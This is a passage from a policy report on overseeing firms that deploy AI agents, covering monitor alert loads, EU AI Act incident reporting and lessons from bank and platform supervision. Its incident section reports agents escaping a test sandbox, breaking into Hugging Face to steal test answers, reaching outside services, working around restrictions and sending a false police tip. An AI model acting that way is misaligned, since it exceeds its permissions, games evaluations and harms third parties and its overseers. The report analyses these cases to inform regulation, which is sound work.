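If the share of changes that are reversed stayed the same while the number of changes doubled, that would be good news about quality, but there would still be twice as many reversals. Reviewers would also have twice as much to read, so each change would get half the attention unless they spent more hours on it or had help. The reversal figures include only mistakes that somebody notices. Software is also a favourable case because code can be tested automatically, whereas no automated test can show whether an unusual invoice is genuine.

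### A million actions a day

When agents take a large number of actions, people can't check every one, so a firm has to rely on automatic monitoring to decide what people look at. This is difficult because harmful actions are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large firm's agents take a million actions a day, 1 in 100,000 of them harmful, and that its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day, the monitor would catch 9 of the 10 harmful actions and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

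| | Actions per day | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

Only about one alert in 1,100 is real. If each alert takes two minutes to review, the firm needs about 333 hours of reviewers' time every day, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Each person would review around 240 alerts a day and find a real one about once a week.

Anyone would struggle to stay alert in that job. After a thousand false alarms, a reviewer would reasonably expect the next one to be false too, and one who dismissed every alert would be right 99.9% of the time. In their interviews, Bollinger and colleagues found a related problem: people review agents less critically as the agents prove useful. A rule that only required a person to review every alert could therefore lead a firm to pay 42 reviewers and still get very little oversight.

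A monitor that caught every harmful action would find only one more a day, and the workload would stay the same. Reducing false alarms helps far more. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 9 in every million harmless actions, a rate roughly 1,100 times lower than 1%.

The firm could instead block every flagged action without waiting for a reviewer. It would then stop nine harmful actions a day and about 10,000 legitimate ones. That might be acceptable if the agent can try another way of finishing the task, but not if 10,000 suppliers go unpaid.

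Sorting alerts by severity makes them easier to review. Suppose 2% of the actions, or 20,000 a day, are ones that could cause serious and lasting damage, such as large payments and changes to bank details. If half of the ten harmful actions are in this group, the monitor will catch four or five of them and raise about 200 false alarms. One person could review these alerts in just under seven hours, at two minutes each. With four or five reviewers, the firm could spend ten minutes on each alert, long enough to phone the supplier.

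The firm can hold these actions until someone approves them, and let easily reversible ones go ahead. For the remaining 9,800 or so alerts, it could check a random sample, use a second monitor to narrow them down, or group alerts that share a cause, since a single wrong setting might account for thousands of them.

Sorting works best when the firm judges severity from the action itself, such as the size of a payment or whether anyone can undo it, because the firm can then set the rules in advance without relying on the model's own assessment. These rules can miss harm that builds up through small actions. An agent that overpays 2,000 suppliers by €40 each loses €80,000 without making one payment large enough to reach the urgent queue. The retailer would also need to limit totals, such as the amount an agent can pay out in a day, and regularly compare payments with deliveries.

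A large firm can spread the cost of building an inventory and a good monitor over many agents, which gives it an advantage over a small firm. It gets no such saving on review, because the number of alerts grows with the number of actions. At the error rates above, a firm whose agents took 100 million actions a day would need about 4,200 people to review every alert, and would still need around 85 to review only the most serious ones.

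## Who must report when an agent does harm, and what gets reported?

A firm that catches its agent doing harm will usually stop the agent before deciding whom to tell. The EU's AI Act places separate reporting duties on deployers of high-risk systems, providers of those systems and developers of the most capable models. Only the developers' duty is in force, because the high-risk rules begin in December 2027 at the earliest. All three duties cover "serious incidents", and deployers must also report a high-risk system that appears dangerous even when used as instructed. Experts disagree about whether a "serious incident" includes an agent breaking into another company's computers.

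### The chain of reports in the EU

Suppose the retailer finds that its hiring agent, a high-risk system, has been rejecting women because of their sex. Under Article 26(5) of the Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the national authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the retailer cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duties. Under the draft, a provider that has not answered within 24 hours counts as unreachable, so the retailer could have to file the provider's report if the provider's support desk is closed for the weekend.

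The provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the report is due as soon as the provider has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at the latest. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

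These time limits run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Article 73 does not explain when the deployer's knowledge counts. If it always counts, a retailer that waits two weeks to tell its vendor about an incident leaves the vendor one day to meet the 15-day limit. The draft guidance does not settle the matter, because it mentions only the provider's awareness when explaining that limit but refers to both parties when discussing infrastructure failures.

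Under Article 73, the provider also must not alter the system before telling the authority if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance gives configuration changes and modified log files as examples. Article 26 has no matching rule for deployers, although the retailer will probably be the one to change the agent's permissions or delete the agent in the first hour after an incident.

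The third duty, in Article 55, applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Providers must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

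| | Deployer of a high-risk system | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer of a most capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Article 26(5) | Article 73 | Article 55 |
| Reports to | Provider, then importer or distributor and national authority | National authority, or the AI Office in some cases | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline for a serious incident | Immediately (24 hours in the draft guidance) | 2, 10 or 15 days | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days in the code) |

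Neither Article 26 nor Article 73 requires anyone to tell the developer of the underlying model, unless the developer is also the provider of the system. If the retailer bought its hiring agent from a small software company, it would report to that company, and both would report to the authority. The developer might hear nothing, even if the fault lay in its model and affected hundreds of other firms. The code partly fills this gap by requiring developers to give users and other outsiders a clear channel for reporting incidents, and to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and databases. However, deployers do not have to use that channel.

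### Which incidents are serious

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list includes only outcomes, so an agent could ignore its instructions, hide what it had done and break into another company's systems without causing a serious incident, as long as the damage was small.

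The draft guidance narrows the definition further. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if the interference is significant and on a large scale. A hiring system that excludes candidates by gender would qualify, but one unfair rejection probably would not. Harm to property counts as serious if the owner can no longer use the property as intended, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. That test fits damaged equipment better than money lost to fraud, so even if the retailer's invoice agent were high-risk, paying €400,000 to a forged supplier might not be a serious incident. The draft also considers the effect on people's livelihoods, so the incident would be more likely to count if the missed payments ruined the real supplier.

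The draft would also exclude incidents caused by users' "wrong, unexpected use" of a system and by their unexpected errors, although it would include misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If the retailer connects its hiring agent to the wrong database, the authority might never receive a report, because the mistake was the retailer's. The exclusion makes sense in a law about unsafe products, but it would leave out many of the failures that an authority overseeing deployers would most want to know about.

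A deployer also has to notice an incident before it can report it. The draft gives the example of a company that pursues only the applications its AI system has passed. The company never meets the women the system rejected, so it may not notice a pattern of rejecting women unless it compares rejection rates. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems, but only on the basis of the provider's instructions. A firm that never compares the rates may have nothing to report, which creates the same perverse incentive that Reed and colleagues identified for record-keeping.

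### The Hugging Face case

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested the definition. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

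OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) is more doubtful even about this one, noting that nobody died or was injured, no critical infrastructure failed, and the attack neither infringed fundamental rights nor seriously harmed property. The European Commission's guidelines say that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding.

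It is also unclear how the Act applies to models that are still being tested. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties to manage systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, which makes it hard to apply to unreleased models.

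OpenAI's own reports do not show a clear threshold either. In the spring, a swarm of its agents posted messages to one another on several public websites, including a disused German-language wiki. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, although *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) found that the wiki incident did not clearly meet any of the four outcomes. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that hosts software packages. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about that incident. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, notes that the law is not entirely clear about how grave an incident must be to require a report.

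American state laws set an even higher threshold for reporting. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they all define the same way. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, in one case more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company would often need a full investigation to establish these facts, but reports are meant to start investigations. California allows 15 days for most reports and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours once their laws take effect at the start of 2027.

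### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

By mid-October 2026, according to *Fortune*, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The table shows how six of the year's incidents became known.

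| Incident | Who ran the agent | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a German wiki, spring | OpenAI | Reuters reported it, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | OpenAI officials had known for weeks |
| RubyGems, May | OpenAI | The Commission confirmed in September that it knew of the incident | Still no formal EU report at that point |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare statistics portal, June | OpenAI | OpenAI discovered it and emailed the government | Government told in September, a month after the discovery |
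| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July | OpenAI came forward five days later |
| False tip to Philadelphia police about unsolved murders, July | Anthropic | Anthropic disclosed it | Two months to detect and report |
| Break-ins at three companies | An outside lab testing Google's Gemini | *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment | Nearly two months before Google told the public |

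In the Medicare case, OpenAI seems to have taken about two months to discover the breach and another month to tell the government. Fischer and Presta report that it sent the email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A strict reporting deadline could have eliminated most of the one-month delay in reporting, but it would not have sped up the discovery, because deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in their case "unacceptable", but that delay also included the time it took to detect the false tip.

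Voluntary reports can also leave out what an authority needs. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission has legal powers over both companies, but according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it was still asking them in November how many incidents had occurred and where the EU had been affected.

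These cases are weak evidence of how often agents fail at banks, retailers or manufacturers. In five of the six, a developer was running its own agents, and in the sixth an outside lab was testing a developer's model. Several involved tests of hacking ability, sometimes with safeguards turned off or with models that the public could not use. A retailer's invoice agent is much more likely to pay the wrong supplier than to break out of a sandbox.

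We can't calculate a failure rate from the published cases because the companies have not said how many tasks their agents completed without trouble. A company that monitors its agents closely will also find more incidents, so OpenAI's long list could partly reflect better detection. The cases do show that even companies with unusual expertise and full access to the model can take months to notice what an agent has done. Other large firms might be even slower, or they might be quicker because a supplier who has not been paid will usually complain.

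### What other laws already require

A large deployer may have to report some of its agents' failures under laws that aren't specific to AI. If the retailer's agent emails 3,000 CVs to the wrong company, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally requires the retailer to report it as a personal data breach.

Cybersecurity law can also apply. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers organisations in critical sectors such as energy, transport and water. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires critical organisations to report major disruptions within 24 hours. Financial firms are subject to separate rules for reporting serious technology failures.

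These laws focus on leaked data, compromised systems and interrupted services, but an agent can do harm without any of those. The invoice agent may use its own account, within its permissions, on a system that works properly, and still pay a fraudster. Securities law may not help much either. A listed company generally has to disclose events that would matter to investors, but a loss of €400,000 is too small to affect a multinational's share price, even if it ruins the supplier.

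| What the retailer's agent does | Would these laws require a report? |
|---|---|
| Emails 3,000 CVs to the wrong company | Probably, as a data breach |
| Disables the ordering system for two days | Perhaps, if cybersecurity law covers the retailer |
| Unfairly rejects qualified applicants | Probably not, since no data has leaked |
| Pays €400,000 to a forged supplier | Probably not, if nobody has broken into the system |
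| Tries to change a supplier's bank details, but the bank blocks it | Probably not |

The last example is a near miss, which the code of practice defines as a situation where a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". NIS2 already makes some near misses reportable, because it covers incidents capable of severely disrupting services even if they have not yet done so. But no such rule would cover an agent whose bad payment fails only because the bank's filter stops it, even though every other firm using the same agent would benefit from knowing about it.

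The AI Act tries to prevent duplicate reports where it overlaps with other reporting laws. If the provider of a high-risk system listed in Annex III already has equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft guidance gives the example of an AI system that decides which districts lose electricity during a shortage. If it systematically cut off poorer areas, the provider would report this under the AI Act. If it caused a blackout that affected everyone equally, the report would go to the authorities for cybersecurity or critical infrastructure.

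This saves work, but it spreads the evidence across authorities. The AI authority might never learn that an agent caused the blackout, and the cybersecurity authority might file it with ordinary software failures. Neither could count how many such failures involved agents unless its reporting form included a question about that.

### Should large deployers have to report more?

The best argument for a wider duty is that an authority cannot learn from failures it never hears about. Under the draft guidance, reporting is meant to give early warning of harmful patterns. If twenty large firms each reported one odd payment by the same accounting agent, an authority could warn everyone else who used it, even if the vendor preferred not to publicise the problem. The Hugging Face case shows the value of openness. Arnold and Llerena credit outside researchers, who had only the published facts, with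 identifying many of the important unanswered questions.

Arnold and Llerena think laws should require a report when an event is unexpected, demonstrates advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure, even if nobody has been hurt. Their proposal concerns developers, and applying it unchanged to deployers could produce far too many reports, because agents often do unexpected things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that existing proposals have different and sometimes conflicting goals, and that the right design depends on the goal. An authority needs names and evidence to punish negligence, but firms that expect a fine are less likely to give the candid reports that other firms could learn from.

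#### Too many reports

In the earlier example of a firm whose agents take a million actions a day, the monitor caught nine harmful actions a day, or about 3,300 a year. If 300 firms of that size reported every one, the authority would receive almost a million reports a year. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take about 150 full-time staff, 50% more than the 100 posts that Germany's draft law proposed for its national body. The figures in the example are invented, but any rule that requires a report for every error has the same problem.

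A severity threshold would remove most of these reports, but it would also remove the near misses. A lower tier could keep those without overwhelming anyone. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the code of practice already does something like this for developers. Developers report only serious incidents, but they must also consider near misses when they reassess their risks. The AI Act itself never mentions near misses.

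A large deployer could similarly report severe incidents one at a time and send the authority a summary of the rest every three months. The retailer's summary might show that its agents tried to change suppliers' bank details 140 times without permission, that the bank blocked 137 attempts and that staff reversed the other three. An official could read that in a minute, but a summary can hide the one attempt that mattered, so the authority would need the power to ask for the underlying records.

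#### The risk of reporting on oneself

A report can also be used as evidence against the firm that files it. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* warns that companies may face civil claims from affected users as well as fines for failing to report. A manager who is unsure whether an incident is serious therefore has a reason to classify it as not serious.

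To reduce this fear, the code of practice states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis thinks this may help explain why OpenAI reported the wiki incident even though the law may not have required it. The statement would be less reassuring to a retailer whose supplier was already suing, because the supplier could still try to use the facts in the report.

Arnold and Llerena recommend clear confidentiality rules, and would let companies anonymise and combine some of their reports. But if a report were fully anonymous, officials could not ask the firm follow-up questions or check whether it had fixed the problem. It might be more practical for the authority to know the firm's name but publish only the lesson. The authority could also promise not to fine a firm merely for reporting a near miss. That promise should not protect the firm from claims by people it had harmed, or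 the packaging supplier would lose its chance of compensation because the retailer had reported the incident.

Protecting firms that report harm would still not make firms look for it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on what a company finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a poor one. A similar minimum for large deployers might require them to keep usable logs, check a random sample of their agents' work and investigate complaints from outsiders.

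#### The same incident on four forms

If an agent at a power company deleted customer records and interrupted the power supply, the company might have to report to a data protection authority, a cybersecurity authority and the authority for critical infrastructure. If the agent was high-risk and the failure also breached fundamental rights, the company would have to report under the AI Act too. The deadlines and definitions would differ, and the engineers trying to restore the power would have to provide most of the answers.

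A common form would let a company report an incident once to every authority with an interest in it. If the form recorded whether an agent was involved, which model it used and who supplied it, authorities could also compare failures across industries. The financial sector already has standard EU templates for reporting major technology incidents, with a glossary and instructions, and the Commission wants to align AI reporting with a common framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Commission has also promised to clarify how the various reporting duties fit together, but its draft guidance leaves much of this for later.

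The first report need not be long. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would get in the way of fixing the problem, the company could send a simple notice, then provide the details once it has dealt with the problem or when officials ask. Article 73 already allows something similar. The power company might at first report only that an agent has deleted records, that the company has stopped the agent and that customers are without electricity.

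A common form would also show how often agents fail, but only if large deployers reported how much work their agents did as well as how many incidents they had. A firm with 40 incidents in ten million payments would then look safer than one with five in ten thousand. An authority would still have to check how thoroughly each firm looked for incidents, because the firm with the worst monitoring could report the lowest failure rate.

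## What do banking and platform rules show about supervising the largest firms?

Finance is the closest working example of oversight through firms that use technology made by others. Large banks buy credit-scoring models, cloud computing and payment software, and supervisors hold the banks responsible for how these products perform. Supervisors can also send in examiners and, in the worst case, withdraw a bank's licence. Online platforms are a useful second case because the EU places extra duties on those with the most users, even though platforms need no licence.

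### Checking a model that someone else built

Banks have long used statistical models, for example to estimate which borrowers will fail to repay. From 2011, the main American guidance on the risks of these models was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

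The guidance centres on validation, which means checking whether a model works as expected, normally before the bank first uses it. Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. If a model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank would have to consider adjusting or rebuilding it.

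Validation depends on what the guidance calls "effective challenge", which requires reviewers with enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing in the bank to get it fixed. The guidance also describes a model inventory, which should help a bank understand its models' risks individually and together, since several models may rely on the same data. Banks should also validate the models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code secret. They can do this by comparing a model's output with their customers' behaviour, much as the retailer in the invoice example can compare its agent's payments with deliveries.

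However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". In April the agencies planned to request information on how banks use these systems, according to the OCC. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, so supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies are also rewriting their guidance on outside suppliers and were still consulting on it in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

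The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap that month with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term from an executive order. It suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. A simple agent that can start payments could therefore rank as riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The retailer's invoice agent, which falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class, would get close attention in a bank. But this framework creates no enforceable requirements either, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out.

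Bank supervisors can ask about agents without waiting for a rule. The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a list of questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting AI, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have usable tools. A group of state attorneys general wants Congress to go further, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

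### A manager who must answer for it

The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, when public confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis. A firm generally needs a regulator's approval before it appoints a senior manager, and it must set out what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

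The TSB case is the clearest precedent for holding a bank responsible for technology it did not build. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built by another company in the same group. The move made it hard for many of its 5.2 million customers to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly. If a bank's AI payments agent failed in a similar way, its managers could not expect to avoid responsibility by blaming the vendor.

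Such penalties are rare. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says the regime covers about 48,000 firms besides banks and insurers. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* counted 64 investigations and one enforcement action after about seven years, with over half of the investigations still open. The fine against the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank was only regulators' third successful case against a senior manager for breaking the regime's conduct rules, according to JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined*. Penalties may be rare because the threat makes managers careful, or because these cases are hard to prove.

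The government and regulators now want to halve the regime's burden. Some changes took effect in April 2026, but others need new legislation. The main target is the certification system, under which firms must assess staff below senior manager level every year. In the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), firms with many certified staff reported making thousands of assessments a year. Most respondents saw no clear evidence that the legal requirement improved accountability, though many of them were regulated firms with an interest in lighter rules. A small minority thought the system encouraged responsibility among more junior staff.

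The reforms would keep senior managers accountable. For large deployers, this suggests making one executive answerable for the firm's agents, and being wary of requiring a yearly certificate for every employee who supervises an agent.

### Watching the suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals with financial firms' dependence on outside technology. It has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial businesses.

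Each firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and mark the ones that support critical or important functions. For those functions, the register must also cover important subcontractors, and the contract must give the firm and its supervisors rights of access and inspection. If a bank bought an invoice agent from an accounting software company, the register could show that the agent depended on a model from one company and servers from another. The retailer has no legal duty to find this out.

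A firm must report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month after that. The first two deadlines are much tighter than the 15 days the EU AI Act allows for most serious incidents.

Some suppliers also come under direct oversight. The European supervisory authorities designate a supplier as critical if its failure could disrupt many financial firms, particularly if those firms could not easily replace it. The first list, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

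The authorities can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and issue recommendations. A supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. It faces no such penalty for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can act against the supplier through its customers, by ordering financial firms to stop using the service. This power would be hard to use if hundreds of banks had no substitute.

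The UK has a similar regime for critical third parties. Reed and colleagues expect it to cover major AI companies by the end of 2026. Designated suppliers must assess themselves every year, test how they would cope with severe disruption and take part in incident exercises. Reed and colleagues warn that foreign governments may object to British rules for their companies. They also doubt that regulators have the expertise to combine all this information and spot a danger to the whole system.

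### Two ways to single out the largest

International regulators identify the largest banks by scoring them on five equally weighted categories, while the EU identifies the largest platforms under its Digital Services Act by their number of users.

| | Global systemically important banks | Very large online platforms |
|---|---|---|
| What regulators measure | Size, links to other financial firms, difficulty of replacing the bank's services, complexity and cross-border activity | Average monthly active users in the EU |
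| Cut-off | A score of 130 basis points (1.3%), with some room for judgement | 45 million, about 10% of the EU's population |
| Main extra duties | More capital, plans for an orderly failure and closer supervision | Yearly risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks and yearly independent audits |

A bank's score is roughly its average share of the worldwide total in the five categories. A bank with 2% of the total for size and 1.5% for each of the other four would score (2 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5) ÷ 5, or 1.6%. That is above the cut-off, so the bank must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-adjusted assets. The highest-scoring bank currently has to hold an extra 2.5%, and an empty band above it at 3.5% discourages further growth. In November 2025 the list contained 29 banks.

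This score estimates how much a bank's failure would harm everyone else, so a bank can reduce its duties by becoming less entangled with other firms. It can also try to look smaller than it is. The Basel Committee, which designed the score, found signs that some banks cut back the relevant activities just before the reporting date. In 2024 it proposed using averages over the year instead of figures from a single date.

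The platform test is simpler, but firms still dispute it. Zalando, an online fashion shop, reported more than 83 million monthly users but claimed that only some of them saw products from outside sellers, the part of its business that the Act covers. In 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that all of them counted, because Zalando could not tell which users had seen those products.

A very large platform must assess how its service could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. It must then reduce those risks and pay an independent auditor to check whether it has met its obligations. The Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It can also charge the platform a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervision, so the budget for supervision does not depend entirely on taxpayers.

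### Have the rules reduced harm?

Most of the evidence is about whether firms followed the rules, and even that record is mixed. In 2024, about 1,000 financial firms took part in a trial of DORA's supplier registers, and only 6.5% of the registers passed every data check. Many of the others failed just a few of the 116 checks, so the problem was partly form-filling. The results still suggest that large deployers would struggle to produce an accurate inventory of their agents at the first attempt, since agents change far more often than supply contracts.

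Platform rules have had a similar start. The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to assess the risk that users will come across illegal content. Reed and colleagues cite a first-year review by Ofcom, the communications regulator, which found that many providers left out important information about governance or did not make clear who was responsible for the assessment. The EU issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms' duties began. It fined the social network X €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. These breaches make a platform harder to scrutinise, but correcting them would not in itself show that users were harmed less.

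The evidence of reduced harm is strongest for bank capital requirements. In 2021 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, concluded that the reforms for systemically important banks had made those banks more resilient and brought net benefits to society. Capital absorbs losses whatever causes them, so this finding is little help in judging whether supervisors can keep a bank's technology under control.

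JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss is more relevant. The bank lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, a year after SR 11-7 came into force and with dozens of OCC examiners working at the bank. It had just adopted a new model to measure the risk of these trades, and its own reviewers had approved it. According to the bank's later investigation, staff ran the model by copying data between spreadsheets, one of which divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. This made the trades look less risky than they were. Neither the bank's independent validation process nor the OCC examiners caught the error in time.

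Supervisors may also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Credit Suisse needed an emergency takeover the same month, despite being on the list of systemically important banks.

These failures do not prove that supervision is useless, because nobody can count the disasters it prevented. To estimate its effect on agents, researchers would need to compare similar firms with and without the rules, or the same firms before and after. An authority could make this possible by introducing duties for large deployers in stages and collecting records of harm from all of them beforehand. The UK and EU regimes took effect for whole groups of firms at once, which makes this comparison much harder.

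### Why autonomous agents strain these rules

Reed and colleagues argue that regulation works best when the responsible person knows about a risk and can control it. With agents, one company often knows about a risk that another controls. A supplier may not know about a weakness in its product, or may keep it secret for commercial reasons. Other risks appear only when a company combines parts from different suppliers. An agent that trusts the bank details in an email may be harmless until the retailer connects it to a payment system that accepts changes without a phone call. The executive responsible for payments could follow every instruction from both suppliers and still miss the danger.

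The UK's Mills Review, published in July 2026, reached a similar conclusion. The FCA had asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The review divides AI use into five modes, from "operator" to "observer", according to how much of the work people hand over. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that the review considers the senior managers regime robust in the first three. In the last two, where people approve the AI's actions or only watch them, the regulator may be unable to identify who was really responsible.

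According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the rules for senior managers will stay the same, though the firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA mainly needs to clarify what counts as reasonable steps. A judge can imagine what a competent manager would have done, but has no similar intuition about software. Reed and colleagues suggest requiring an agent to perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. This is workable for a single decision, but copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes. Each copy could do no worse than an average clerk, yet together they could lose far more money than a team of clerks would.

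Supervision after the fact also becomes less useful with AI agents. A bank supervisor would normally investigate a failure, find its cause and warn other banks. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent may act differently the next time it receives the same input, so a single failure may reveal little about what it or similar agents will do later. The delay also matters, because an agent that makes 2,000 payments a day would make about 130,000 between one quarterly review and the next.

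A bank can't say exactly why one borrower defaulted, but it can test a credit model against thousands of past loans. A retailer that uses an AI agent to pay invoices could check the agent's payments in the same way. If the agent pays one invoice in 1,000 wrongly, a check of 10,000 payments should find about ten mistakes. But such a check is likely to miss rare failures. If the agent makes a disastrous payment once in a million, the same check has only a 1% chance of including one. For those failures, the retailer needs limits that apply before the money leaves.

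Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) report in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that the Mills Review also concludes that supervisors can no longer work firm by firm, because firms share AI systems. A supervisor with data from many banks could notice that fraud losses had risen after a model update, even if the rise at each bank was too small to stand out. Reed and colleagues cite a UK parliamentary committee's recommendation for AI-specific stress tests, which could show what would happen if a widely used model failed everywhere on the same day.

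The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) recommends that the regulator build its own supervisory agents to handle all this information. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* notes that people would still approve important actions. These agents could speed up supervision, but the regulator would then have to oversee its own agents as well as the banks'. That would be especially hard if both ran on the same models and missed the same things.

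Platform law shows another weakness, which is that rules often assume a particular way of doing business that AI can change. When Ofcom investigated illegal AI-generated images on X, it could examine whether X had dealt with the risk that users would see them there, but not how the separate Grok service created them, because that service fell outside the relevant duties. A law for large deployers could have similar gaps if it defined agents too narrowly around today's products.

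### Supervision without a licence

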